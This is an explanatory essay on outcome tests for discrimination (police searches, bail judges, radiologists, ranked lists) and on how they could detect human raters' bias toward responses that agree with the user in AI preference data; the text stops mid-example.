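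If area chairs had held these papers to a higher bar, both the accepted and the rejected ones should later have done better than comparable papers from top institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 tests covering prestige, country and gender, using measures such as citations and where rejected papers eventually appeared. None gave reliable evidence of a higher bar. For mixed pairs, there is no need to test the losing responses separately, because a losing response is right exactly when the winning one is wrong.

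Ibrahim and colleagues do not treat the result as proof of fairness. The gap in acceptance was 3.4 points when an earlier public draft could reveal the authors' names, but only 0.2 points otherwise. Area chairs may have used an author's institution as an accurate clue to quality. The test might not detect this because the threshold would still be the same for everyone, even though ICLR reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. Raters have no similar rule against using agreement with the user as a clue.

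### Estimating the thresholds

The robust test can indicate the direction of a bias but not its size. The threshold test, which Simoiu and colleagues developed for their study of North Carolina, estimates each group's threshold by making stronger assumptions. It assumes that the chance of finding contraband follows a beta distribution for each race in each police department. The distribution has an average and a number that describes how tightly the chances cluster around it. Officers search everyone above a threshold, so

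search rate = share of the distribution above the threshold

success rate = average of the distribution above the threshold

So each race in each department has three unknown quantities but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues show that opposite biases can produce the same rates. In their example, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with success rates of 39% and 44%. The search thresholds could be 30% and 35%, which is bias against the first group, or 30% and 25%, which is bias against the second. The robust test would indicate bias against the first group in both cases. It would be wrong in the latter case, where the distributions violate the test's condition.

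To make the problem solvable, the researchers assume that each distribution combines a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. This leaves fewer unknowns than observed rates if there are at least three races and five departments. They fit the whole model at once with Bayesian methods, which also give an uncertainty range for each threshold.

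In 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local departments, the estimated thresholds averaged 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. Search and success rates both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and gave conflicting results in 42, but the threshold test found a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly all of them. The model also passed a placebo check, since the thresholds hardly differed when the researchers replaced race with the day of the week.

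The estimated thresholds were less stable than the order of the groups. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches based on probable cause and excluded those probably linked to probation, the threshold for white drivers rose to 40%, compared with 8% for Black drivers. A higher legal standard explains some of the increase, but the estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distributions.

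Other distributions can give similar answers. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) replaced the beta distribution with one based on two overlapping bell curves, one for people carrying weapons and one for everyone else. On New York frisks, the new thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones, and fitting the model took 42 seconds instead of nearly two hours.

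Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, got a less reassuring result when they fitted this faster version separately to New York stops made in daylight and in darkness around dusk. The estimated distributions of risk were very different, although the people on the street should have been much the same. Their alternative test forces the distributions to match and does not allow thresholds to rise after dark. In simulations, it found more of the biased precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulated data obeyed both restrictions, which gave the alternative test an advantage.

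An analyst can check every pair in preference data, so a single subject has three observed figures (how often the endorsing response wins, and how often each type of winner is right) and three unknowns (the average and spread of p, and the threshold). The analyst can therefore fit a beta model without assumptions that link different subjects. In the worked case, this model recovers the true threshold of 40%. Pierson and colleagues' curve gives almost the same answer, but a distribution with only two possible values of p, 25% and 63%, would fit equally well with any threshold between those values.

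Random errors cause another problem. Pierson and colleagues found that the estimated thresholds fell steadily as they added noise to simulated frisk decisions, though the gap between races remained. In pairs the analyst compares a single threshold with 50%, so its level matters. Suppose users are right 40% of the time and one in ten of an unbiased rater's labels is reversed at random. Fitting Pierson and colleagues' curve would then give a threshold of about 46% instead of 50%, which looks like a mild preference for agreement. The robust test would correctly remain inconclusive. It is also much simpler to use. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, which Goel co-wrote, lists the need for statistical expertise as one of the threshold test's main limitations.

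### Comparing groups of raters

Anwar and Fang avoid assumptions about how risk differs between races by comparing groups of officers. An unprejudiced officer may be more or less willing to search than a colleague, but this willingness should not depend on the motorist's race. So if white troopers search white motorists more often than Black troopers do, they should also search Black motorists more often. If the order reverses, at least one group of troopers is prejudiced. This test requires both groups of troopers to meet similar motorists and to be equally good at spotting signs of guilt.

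Anwar and Fang studied 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches in Florida, resampling the data to account for differences in where troopers worked. The pattern described earlier for white motorists held for motorists of every race: white troopers searched most often and had the lowest success rate, Black troopers searched least often and had the highest, and Hispanic troopers fell in between. The model predicts this pattern when troopers differ only in how much evidence they require, so the data gave no evidence that one group of troopers was more prejudiced than another. In data from Boston, however, Black officers searched white motorists more often than white officers did, and white officers searched Black motorists more often than Black officers did, so at least one group appeared to be prejudiced.

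The Florida result does not show that the troopers were unbiased. They searched 0.8% of the white motorists they stopped and 1.3% of the Black motorists, and found contraband in 25% and 21% of those searches. Under Gaebler and Goel's robust test, the higher search rate and lower success rate for Black motorists are evidence of discrimination against them. Both results could be correct, because a bias that all troopers share does not reverse the order of the trooper groups' search rates. Anwar and Fang's test can even miss a bias that only one group of troopers has, if that group also searches everyone more often. But Anwar and Fang would not accept the robust test's conclusion from these figures, because they allow the signs of guilt to differ between races in any way, including ways that violate the monotone likelihood ratio condition.

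This method applies most directly to ratings of single responses, such as thumbs up or down. Suppose one group of raters approves 70% of endorsing responses and 60% of disputing ones, while another group, rating the same responses, approves 60% of the endorsing ones and 65% of the disputing ones. Each group is more generous than the other to one type of response, so if they are equally well informed, at least one group uses different standards for the two types. If the first group had approved more of both types, it might just be more lenient.

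In forced choices between an endorsing and a disputing response, a group that picks one type more often must pick the other less often, so the order of the groups always reverses. Leniency cannot explain a difference in win rates here, because an unbiased rater's threshold can only be 50%. Two unbiased groups with the same information should therefore have the same win rates. If endorsing responses win 50% of the time with one group and 65% with the other, at least one group is biased, but the win rates alone cannot show which. Adding correctness rates may identify the biased group. In the worked case with a = b = 2, the robust test would identify the group at 65% as favoring agreement.

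The requirement of equal information is harder to meet with raters than with highway troopers, because some raters know much more about a subject than others. On the subject in the table where users are usually wrong, well-informed, unbiased raters pick the endorsing response in 30% of pairs. Raters who cannot tell the pairs apart, but know that users are right only 28.5% of the time, never pick it. The result is a 30-point gap without any bias. Checking success rates, as Anwar and Fang do, would not reveal the difference in knowledge, because the informed raters pick the disputing response less often and are right more often when they do, and a difference in threshold alone would produce the same pattern. Comparing raters with similar scores on questions with known answers would reduce this problem.

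*An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice* (2022) uses differences between officers to look for prejudice that a whole force might share. It treats each officer's search rate and success as a point on a curve that flattens as searches extend to less suspicious drivers. The slope at that point is the officer's standard of evidence, so different slopes for drivers of different races indicate prejudice.

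## Finding the borderline cases

A rater's bias changes only the choices near the threshold, while averages also include the clear-cut pairs. The marginal outcome test therefore compares outcomes across groups for the borderline cases only.

When a judge decides whom to release before trial, a borderline defendant is one whose risk of misconduct equals the judge's threshold. If she uses one threshold for everyone, her borderline white and Black defendants will be equally risky. If she accepts more risk from white defendants, her borderline white defendants will be riskier than her borderline Black defendants.

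When a rater must choose between two responses, the only borderline cases are pairs where the rater is indifferent between them. If the rater is unbiased, the response that agrees with the user should be right in half of these pairs. If it is right less often, the rater favors agreement, provided that outcomes in borderline cases reveal bias. Canay and colleagues show that they do not always do so.

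Ordinary records do not show which cases were borderline. An analyst can look for them among cases where strict and lenient decision makers disagree, items next to each other in a ranking, or choices that raters described as close.

### Where strict and lenient judges disagree

Many courts assign cases to judges by rota, so chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a strict judge or a lenient one. The defendants whom only the lenient judge would release are the borderline cases. Nobody can pick them out individually, but their average outcome follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants, with these results:

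| | Stricter judge releases | Rearrests, as a share of all her defendants | More lenient judge releases | Rearrests, as a share of all her defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 70% | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Black defendants | 60% | 9% | 70% | 11% |

Police cannot rearrest someone who is already in jail, so the extra rearrests must come from the extra releases. Among borderline white defendants, the rearrest rate is

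(10 − 7) / (80 − 70) = 30%

and among borderline Black defendants it is (11 − 9) / (70 − 60), or 20%. The judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The averages suggest the opposite, because police rearrested 16% of the Black defendants whom the lenient judge released and only 12.5% of the white ones.

Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use differences between decision makers in this way, mostly to measure the effects of decisions such as detention or foster care. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used the method to test for bias. They used 162,836 cases from Philadelphia and 93,417 from Miami, where judges rotate through bail hearings. For each case, they measured the judge's leniency from her other cases, separately for white and Black defendants, to allow for judges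 who are lenient with one group and strict with the other. The most lenient judge was about 54 percentage points more likely to release a defendant than the strictest.

The borderline rearrest rate was 23.6% for white defendants and 1.4% for Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. A second method, which gives every judge equal weight, put the gap at 23.1 points. When Arnold and colleagues compared averages on the same data, the result pointed to bias against white defendants. Anwar and Fang's test, which compares groups of decision makers, detected no bias because white and Black judges shared it.

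The evidence for a bias is reasonably strong, but the size of the bias is uncertain. A gap as large as 22.2 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time if there were no bias. Nearly all the evidence comes from Miami, where 170 judges helped out in the bail court, each working weekend shifts only once or twice a year. Philadelphia had only seven judges, and they differed so much in leniency that the defendants they disagreed about were not all borderline. Arnold and colleagues calculate that this could distort the Philadelphia estimate by up to 16.4 points, compared with 1.6 in Miami.

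The rate of 1.4% is also strangely low. A judge who ranked defendants correctly would release the safest first, so her borderline releases would be the riskiest people she let out. But among Black defendants, the borderline releases were safer than the average release. Arnold and colleagues infer that the judges made large errors about Black defendants, in that they all released some risky ones but disagreed about whether to release safer ones. They think inaccurate stereotypes explain this better than hostility does, partly because the gap in Miami was 48.7 points among inexperienced judges and not statistically significant among experienced ones. But the difference between the two groups of judges could be due to chance.

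### Comparing equally good cases

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used random assignment to measure how much more often judges release white defendants than Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. This gap includes the effect of accurate statistical discrimination, which the marginal outcome test is designed to exclude. A judge who correctly uses race to predict risk may apply the same risk threshold to everyone and still detain a larger share of Black than white defendants who would have caused no trouble.

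Nobody sees how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers first had to estimate the average risk in each group. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rates among that judge's defendants would show these averages. Since no such judge exists, the researchers took the misconduct rates among defendants released by the most lenient judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They then used the two averages to reweight the released defendants so that both groups had the same mix of risks.

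In 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants at the same court and time. The researchers estimate that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, was between white and Black defendants who would have behaved alike if released. Using a further model, they attributed the 4.2 points to both racial bias and accurate statistical discrimination. These estimates depend on the extrapolation, although several versions of it gave similar results.

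For preference pairs with a checked answer, an analyst can calculate this quantity without extrapolating, because the check also covers the losing response. On the subject where users are usually wrong, an unbiased rater picks the endorsing response in 63% of the pairs where it is right, and the disputing response in 83% of the pairs where that one is right. The 20-point gap arises because the rater correctly expects most users to be mistaken. For a biased rater who lowers the threshold for endorsing to 40%, the figures are 79% and 76%, so this rater appears to treat correct responses of both types almost equally. The comparison can tell a developer which kind of correct response loses more often, but it doesn't reliably show whether raters favor agreement.

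### Routing pairs to raters at random

To apply the judge method to ratings, a developer would randomly assign mixed pairs to raters who differ in how readily they pick endorsing responses. The table shows four equally well-informed raters judging the balanced subject from the robust test's worked example, where the endorsing response's chance of being right clusters around 50%.

| Rater | Threshold for endorsing | Picks endorsing response | Picks it and it is right, as a share of all pairs | Share of extra picks that are right, compared with the rater above |
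|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35.2% | 26.2% | |
| B | 50% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 64.8% | 41.0% | 45% |
| D | 30% | 78.4% | 45.8% | 35% |

The analyst sees everything except the thresholds. Rater C picks the endorsing response 14.8 percentage points more often than rater B, but correctly picks it only 6.6 points more often, so the extra picks are right 45% of the time. Since that is less than half, C's threshold must be below 50%, and C favors agreement. The endorsing responses that B accepted and A turned down were right 55% of the time, so A is too hard on agreement.

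The calculation requires a rater ID for each label, random assignment of questions to raters, and an independent check of which response was right. Without random assignment, some raters might mostly see medical questions and others history questions, and a difference in their win rates may come from the questions. Chyn and colleagues also require that judges in judge studies influence the outcome only through the decision being studied. Ratings meet this requirement automatically, because a rater's pick cannot change whether the user's belief is true.

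The method also needs many labels, because it estimates one small difference between raters and divides it by another. To distinguish 45% from 50% reliably, the analyst would need about 20,000 checked pairs from rater B and another 20,000 from rater C. If both raters judged the same pairs, about 2,700 would be enough, because the analyst could look directly at the pairs where only C picked the endorsing response. Pooling raters into a stricter and a more lenient group would spread the labeling across more raters.

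### When raters differ in skill

An analyst who uses disagreements between strict and lenient decision makers to find borderline cases has to assume that the decision makers differ only in leniency. Under this assumption, which economists call monotonicity, if a strict judge would release a defendant, every more lenient judge would too. The assumption fails if judges rank cases differently, for example because one is harsh on drug offenses and another on fraud, or because one is better at judging risk. The New York study, which did not look for borderline cases, could measure its gap without this assumption.

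In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where patients are assigned to radiologists more or less by chance. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in about 6% of patients and others in about 11%. Those who diagnosed more also missed more cases, which would not happen if radiologists differed only in how much evidence they required. An analyst who ignored this and applied the judge method would conclude that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with pneumonia.

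Differences in skill can explain the pattern. Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists consider a missed case about eight times as bad as a false alarm, so it makes sense for a radiologist who reads X-rays poorly to diagnose more patients to be safe, and that radiologist will still miss some cases. In the revised version of the paper, they attribute 39% of the variation in diagnoses to skill. They also point out a similar pattern among Black defendants in the Miami and Philadelphia study, where more lenient judges released more of them with hardly any increase in crime. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang had found no sign that lenient and strict judges differed in how well they predicted risk, but their check could compare defendants only on recorded characteristics.

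Differences in skill would cause similar errors with raters. Take the informed and uninformed raters from the earlier comparison of groups, neither of whom is biased. The informed rater picks the endorsing response in 30% of pairs, and it is right in 18% of all pairs. The uninformed rater never picks it. The formula gives

(18 − 0) / (30 − 0) = 60%

The analyst would conclude that the second rater penalized agreement too heavily, although this rater is merely uninformed. If the second rater instead picked at random, they would pick the endorsing response in 50% of pairs and be right to do so in about 14% of all pairs. The extra picks would then appear to be right −19% of the time. The analyst would know something was wrong because that figure is impossible, whereas 60% looks like an ordinary result.

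Panels of judges who decide the same case offer direct evidence of how often monotonicity fails. *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) describes economist Henrik Sigstad's study of more than 2,900 such cases in five settings, including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. In up to half of the disagreements, a judge voted for the tougher outcome while a generally stricter colleague did not. But Sigstad found little distortion in standard estimates of how court decisions affect people, because the judges who voted for the tougher outcome were still stricter on average.

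This is only partly reassuring for a test of bias. Chyn and colleagues explain that such average agreement is enough to estimate an average effect, but that identifying outcomes at the margin requires strict monotonicity. Raters may well violate it as often as judges do. Chan's radiologists were specialists who all read the same kind of image, while raters judge questions on many subjects and may have no training in most of them.

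A developer can measure the problem by giving several raters the same pairs. Suppose a lenient rater alone picks the endorsing response in 20% of pairs, where it is right 45% of the time. The stricter rater alone picks it in another 5%, where it is right 60% of the time. Monotonicity rules out the second kind of disagreement, which here makes up a fifth of the total. The formula for randomly routed pairs would give

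(0.20 × 45% − 0.05 × 60%) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 40%

which is 5 points too low for the pairs that only the lenient rater accepted. Without shared pairs, the analyst would have to rely on statistical tests such as those that Frandsen and colleagues propose in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* and Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2025) in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*. These check whether the outcomes across all decision makers are compatible with monotonicity and the other assumptions taken together, so a failure does not reveal which assumption is wrong.

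### Neighbors in a ranking

Some raters rank several responses instead of choosing between two. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Two adjacent responses in a ranking are usually closer in quality than two drawn at random, so the rater's choice between them is more likely to be borderline.

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, developed a test from this idea. An unbiased ranker who wants the best candidates near the top will sort them by expected outcome. Candidates in one position should then do at least as well on average as those in the next position down, whichever groups the two belong to:

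average outcome at rank k − average outcome at rank k + 1 ≥ 0

If men ranked just below women do better than those women, the ranker could improve the list by swapping them, which is evidence of bias against men. Comparing neighbors is enough, because the inequalities for more distant ranks follow from those for adjacent ones.

The researchers applied the test to a since-retired algorithm that LinkedIn used to decide whom to notify about a job. They ranked up to 11 notified candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs by the algorithm's score. The outcome combined whether a candidate applied and whether a recruiter responded. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man had the better average outcome at all ten positions, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. Men also did better at every position when they ranked directly above women. The algorithm was therefore placing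 men too low. The researchers had the scores, so they could confirm this by comparing men and women with the same score, and the men did better.

The test can miss a small bias. The candidate an unbiased ranker places higher is normally somewhat better than the next one down, so the inequality fails only when a bias outweighs that difference. Roth and colleagues prove that if every inequality holds, some unbiased ranker with suitable information could have produced the same rankings and outcomes, so nothing else in the data can reveal the bias.

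With two responses, one of which is right, the test only requires the winners of each type to be right at least half the time. On the subject where users are usually wrong, the biased rater would pass, because 56% of that rater's endorsing winners are right. The test is more sensitive with longer lists because neighboring responses are closer in quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a rater gives endorsing responses a bonus of 0.15. In lists of four, neighbors differ by roughly 0.2, so an endorsing response will usually be better than the disputing one just below it. In lists of nine, neighbors differ by about 0.1, so the endorsing response will on average be worse.

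This works only if quality varies among the responses of each type. When every response in a list addresses the same belief, the responses that endorse it are either all right or all wrong, so an analyst who scores them only as right or wrong learns little from the extra responses. A finer criterion would help, such as the number of factual errors an independent expert finds in each response.

### Choices that raters marked as close

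Raters can also report directly how close a choice was. Many rating forms ask whether the preferred response is slightly, clearly or much better, and a "slightly better" label suggests that the rater nearly chose the other one. Court records seldom show how close a decision was. Using these labels can work with a single rater, so it does not need monotonicity.

Suppose that, on the subject where users are usually wrong, a rater marks a choice as slight when the endorsing response's chance of being right is within 10 points of the rater's threshold for endorsing. For an unbiased rater, slight endorsing winners are right 60% of the time and slight disputing winners 55%, compared with 60% and 85% among all winners. Restricting the comparison to close calls therefore removes most of the misleading gap. If the rater's threshold is 40%, slight endorsing winners are right only 45% of the time, which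 is less than half and so reveals the bias on a subject where the robust test was inconclusive.

The weak point is that raters may mark a response "slightly" better when they are certain it is better but think the difference is unimportant, for instance when it corrects a trivial date. Raters may also use the scale differently for disputing and endorsing responses. A polite rater who is sure that the user is wrong might still mark the disputing response as only slightly better. Disputing responses that won by a slight margin would then be right more often than endorsing responses that did, even if the rater's threshold was 50%.

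An analyst can check part of this by comparing how often choices are correct at each level of the scale, separately for each trait. If "much better" choices are correct no more often than "slightly better" ones, the scale does not measure doubt about the criterion. Comparing each rater's labels with that rater's other labels also makes sense, because one rater may choose "slightly" where another would choose "clearly".

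### What public datasets record

Few public preference datasets contain what these methods need. The public HH-RLHF files give only the chosen and rejected responses, while the early Chatbot Arena conversations and PRISM also include codes for the raters. OpenAssistant, which volunteers built in 2023, contains rankings of several replies to the same message. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and the Allen Institute for AI's MultiPref, both from 2024, record how strongly raters preferred one response to another.

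| Dataset | Codes for individual raters | Several raters judge the same responses | More than two responses compared | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Yes | No | No | Ties only |
| PRISM | Yes | No | Up to four | Scores from 1 to 100 |
| OpenAssistant | No | Yes, merged into one ranking | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Yes | No | Three levels |
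| MultiPref | Yes | Four per pair | No | Two levels |

In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people mostly rated answers to prompts they had written. Someone who picks endorsing responses unusually often may ask about things they already understand, so comparing strict and lenient raters would not isolate borderline cases. PRISM's scores could still support the ranked-list test or a comparison of near-ties. OpenAssistant's merged rankings could show a bias that most of its volunteers shared, but could not be used to identify which volunteers had it.

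MultiPref comes closest to meeting the requirements. Its four labels per pair would let an analyst find the pairs on which strict and lenient raters disagree, count how often they disagree in the opposite direction from what the raters' strictness predicts, and compare the results with the choices raters marked as slight preferences. The analyst would still have to select pairs in which one response endorses a user's belief and the other disputes it, and then check whether the belief is true, because none of these datasets includes an independent verdict on which response was right.

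## What borderline cases can and cannot prove

Canay and colleagues argue that even an analyst who knows exactly which cases were borderline and how each one turned out may learn nothing about bias from them. Decision makers often care about more than the outcome the analyst measures. These other considerations can create a gap in outcomes between two groups' borderline cases when there is no bias, or hide a bias that exists. Ratings can have the same problem, because a rater who compares two answers for accuracy may also care about their tone.

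### Three models of a decision

The argument uses a family of models named after the economist A. D. Roy. In 1951 Roy described a world in which people choose between hunting and fishing. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, he wanted to know whether people who are relatively better at hunting will hunt and those relatively better at fishing will fish. In this original model, people choose whichever gives them the better result.

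The extended Roy model is looser. A judge estimates each defendant's risk of misconduct and compares it with a cutoff. Different judges may have different cutoffs, and a biased judge may have different cutoffs for white and Black defendants. But the cutoff cannot depend on anything else that the analyst does not see. The raters in the earlier examples, who had one cutoff for endorsing responses and another for disputing them, fit this model.

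In the generalized Roy model, the cutoff can vary with anything the judge notices about a defendant. The judge follows the rule

release if risk ≤ c + λ + β

where risk is the true average risk of defendants with the same race and other characteristics. The first part of the cutoff, c, is the harm that detention would do, such as the loss of a job. The second, λ, is the gap between the measured risk and the judge's own estimate of it, which can come from her mistakes or from a poor measure of misconduct. The third, β, is her taste for or against releasing this kind of person.

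The test works under the extended model. Canay and colleagues prove that the difference in risk between borderline white and Black defendants equals the difference between the judge's two cutoffs, so the test also measures the size of the bias. But it can't distinguish a taste for discrimination from a mistaken belief, or from a judge's view that detention does more harm to one group.

The test can fail under the generalized model. A judge might ignore race when she sets her cutoff but be wary of releasing people with long records, perhaps because she fears public criticism. Suppose her cutoff is a 50% risk of misconduct, minus 5 points for each previous arrest. The risk is 10% plus 5 points per arrest for white defendants, and 5 points per arrest for Black defendants. She is then indifferent about white defendants with four arrests, whose risk is 30%, and Black defendants with five arrests,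 whose risk is 25%. The borderline white defendants are riskier, so the test indicates bias against Black defendants, even though she applies the same cutoff to any two people with the same record.

Canay and colleagues show that the test can indicate bias where none exists, miss bias that does exist, or indicate bias against the group that the decision maker favors. All three errors can occur even when risk and the cutoff both change smoothly and in one direction as, for example, a criminal record gets longer.

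### A rater who also cares about tone

The same errors can arise in ratings. Take a rater who has no preference for agreement and correctly estimates how likely each response is to be right, but who also gives credit for tone. A better tone is worth as much to this rater as 20 percentage points of probability. The endorsing response has the better tone in half the pairs, regardless of which response is right. If p is the chance that the endorsing response is right, the rater picks it when

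p + tone ≥ 0.5

where tone is +0.2 or −0.2. The rater is therefore indifferent at a 30% chance when the endorsing response has the better tone, and at a 70% chance when the disputing response does.

Both kinds of pair are borderline, so the result depends on how common each kind is. On a subject where users are usually wrong, more pairs will have a chance near 30% than near 70%. If the first kind is three times as common, the endorsing response is right in

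0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%

of borderline pairs. An analyst who expected 50% would conclude that the rater favors agreement. A beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 3.3, for which users are right 38% of the time, produces this result.

The table also includes raters who do favor agreement and give the endorsing response a bonus on top of any credit for tone. Its rows contain all three wrong verdicts.

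| Bonus for agreement | Borderline chance if endorsing has the better tone | Borderline chance if disputing has the better tone | Share of borderline pairs in which endorsing has the better tone | Endorsing is right in | The test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 75% | 40% | Favors agreement |
| 0.10 | 20% | 60% | 25% | 50% | No bias |
| 0.05 | 25% | 65% | 25% | 55% | Too hard on agreement |

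The effects of tone don't cancel out in this example, even though tone has nothing to do with endorsement. Tone moves the borderline to two different places, and the number of pairs at each place depends on how often users are right. Canay and colleagues stress this point because earlier researchers worried about prediction errors and other considerations only if they were related to race.

In pairwise ratings, an analyst can reduce the problem by choosing subjects on which the chances are spread symmetrically around 50%. The two kinds of borderline pair are then equally common, and a rater with no bonus for agreement passes the test. With a = b = 2 and a bonus of 0.10, the endorsing response would be right in 44% of borderline pairs, so the test would still detect the bias but understate its size.

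Comparing subjects also helps distinguish a taste for agreement from other explanations. On a mirror-image subject, where users are right 62% of the time, the unbiased rater's borderline endorsements would be right 60% of the time, and the test would make the rater look too hard on agreement. A simple taste for agreement would push that share below 50% on both subjects. If the apparent bias changes direction between subjects, a taste for agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change could come from tone or from a mistaken belief that users are right half the time on every subject.

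### Hull's reply

Hull reaches a different conclusion because he counts a judge as biased unless she predicts the mandated outcome accurately and applies the same threshold to everyone. He assumes only that she could in principle rank defendants from most to least suitable for release, and that she would be indifferent between releasing and detaining some defendants of each race.

His first proposition is that a judge who predicts accurately but uses a different threshold for each race will always fail the test. His second is that a judge who fails the test either predicts inaccurately or uses more than one threshold. Both follow from the definition of an accurate estimate. If a rater's estimates are accurate, the endorsing response must be right in half of the pairs where the rater gives it a 50% chance of being right. If it is right in only 40% of borderline pairs, either the rater was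 not using a 50% threshold or the estimates were wrong.

By this definition, the rater who gives credit for tone is biased, and so is the judge who dislikes long records. That judge releases white defendants with up to four arrests and Black defendants with up to five. A second judge who cared only about risk, but accepted a 30% risk from white defendants and a 25% risk from Black defendants, would release the same people. No one could tell the two judges apart from records of decisions and outcomes, yet Canay and colleagues would call only the second biased.

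Hull's main objection to their definition is that it depends on what the analyst assumes the judge knew. The same decisions can look biased under one assumption about her information and unbiased under another. That information is hard to specify even in theory, since judges may rely on impressions from interviews with defendants. His own definition does not require the analyst to specify it.

Hull's third proposition concerns how borderline outcomes change as a judge releases more people. If she ranks defendants by accurate predictions, she releases the safest first, so the borderline risk rises with her release rate. Hull proves that the reverse also holds. If borderline risk rises steadily within each race, some set of information would make her predictions accurate, though her thresholds may still differ by race. This gives the following classification:

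| | Borderline risk is equal across races | Borderline risk differs by race |
|---|---|---|
| It rises with the release rate for both races | Accurate statistical discrimination | Taste-based discrimination |
| It does not rise for at least one race | Biased beliefs | Biased beliefs |

"Biased beliefs" here includes accurate predictions of the wrong outcome. If the judges in the Miami and Philadelphia bail data all ranked defendants in the same order, they would fall in the bottom row of Hull's classification, because their borderline Black defendants were safer than the average Black defendant they released.

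The slope can also reveal a problem with a rater who passes the basic test. Suppose users are right half the time, and a rater who knows nothing about the subject picks the endorsing response at random in 80% of pairs. The borderline pairs are no different from any others, so the endorsing response is right in half of them and the rater passes. A reward model would still learn to score endorsing responses 1.4 points higher. If a rater predicts accurately, borderline endorsements should be right less often as the rater picks more of them, but this rater's would still be right 50% of the time. Hull describes a similar pattern among the Texas troopers, who searched minority drivers more often.

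But not every omitted payoff can be detected from the slope. If the rater who values tone also gave endorsing responses a penalty of 0.1, they would be right in 46% of borderline pairs. With no penalty the figure is 40%, and with a bonus of 0.1 it is 35%. The figure falls steadily, as it would for accurate predictions, so under Hull's classification this rater would count as having a taste for agreement.

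Canay and colleagues object to drawing such a strong conclusion from a slope. They had shown that the extended model implies rising borderline risk, but data consistent with a model do not prove it true. They compare this to an estimated treatment effect, which may be consistent with everyone benefiting equally without showing that everyone did.

### A disagreement about what bias is

The study of bail in Miami and Philadelphia was the main target of the criticism. In *Correction Appendix to "Racial Bias in Bail Decisions"* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concede that their formal definition of bias was not precise enough and restate it as a difference between a judge's thresholds at the margin. In *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* (2020), they argue that their critics' definition misses real discrimination because it compares only people who are alike in everything except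 race.

They give the example of two zip codes whose residents are equally risky. Black people make up 99% of defendants from one and 1% from the other. A judge is stricter with everyone from the first zip code because she is hostile to Black people. She treats Black and white defendants from the same zip code alike, so she would not count as biased under a definition that holds neighborhood fixed. A comparison of borderline cases would probably detect the bias.

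They also complained that, under the definition, a judge was biased only if he or she favored one race in every kind of case. Judges who were harsher on poor Black defendants but not on rich ones would not count as biased, even if 99% of defendants were poor. The later version of Canay and colleagues' paper adds a category for judges who are biased only in some kinds of cases.

Canay and colleagues object that the restated definition compares defendants who differ in more than race. The definition would label the judge with the arrest rule biased, although race plays no part in her cutoff. It could also clear a judge who always sets a stricter cutoff for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical records.

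The two sides also describe a judge's job differently. Hull limits it to controlling misconduct, while Canay and colleagues cite American Bar Association standards under which judges should also consider the hardship of detention. If only misconduct counts, a judge who accepts more risk from defendants who would lose their jobs is departing from her mandate. If hardship also counts, she is following the standards, and a test based only on misconduct may wrongly classify her as biased.

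For feedback data, the answer depends on what the developer told the raters. If raters were told to pick the more accurate response, credit for tone is an error, and the 40% figure correctly shows that something is wrong with the labels. The error also changes how often raters pick the endorsing response. On the subject where users are right 38% of the time, a rater who considered only accuracy would pick it in 27% of pairs, while the rater who values tone picks it in 34%. Credit for tone works like random noise here and pulls the rate toward 50%, which helps the endorsing response wherever a rater judging only accuracy would pick it less than half the time. Telling this rater to stop favoring agreement would not help, because the rater is rewarding tone.

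If the instructions were to pick the more helpful response, and the developer counts tone as part of helpfulness, the labels are what the developer asked for and the 40% is a false alarm. If the instructions were vaguer than either of these, the developer first has to decide what the ratings were meant to measure.

### When a fair rule fails the test

*Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) describes another way a fair decision maker can fail an outcome test. In its model, characteristics such as a defendant's job or record matter only as clues, so the objection about omitted payoffs does not apply. The failure arises instead when the decision maker commits to a rule in advance and people know the rule and adjust their behavior to it. A police department's guidance on whom to stop or a bank's lending algorithm could meet both conditions.

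For a simple case, suppose that finding contraband is worth 1 to a police chief and each search costs 0.3. If searches deter nobody, the chief should search drivers until the chance of a find falls to 30%. Now suppose that in one group, each extra search also deters some drivers from carrying contraband, and that this is worth 0.1. The chief should then search that group until the chance falls to 20%, because

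0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

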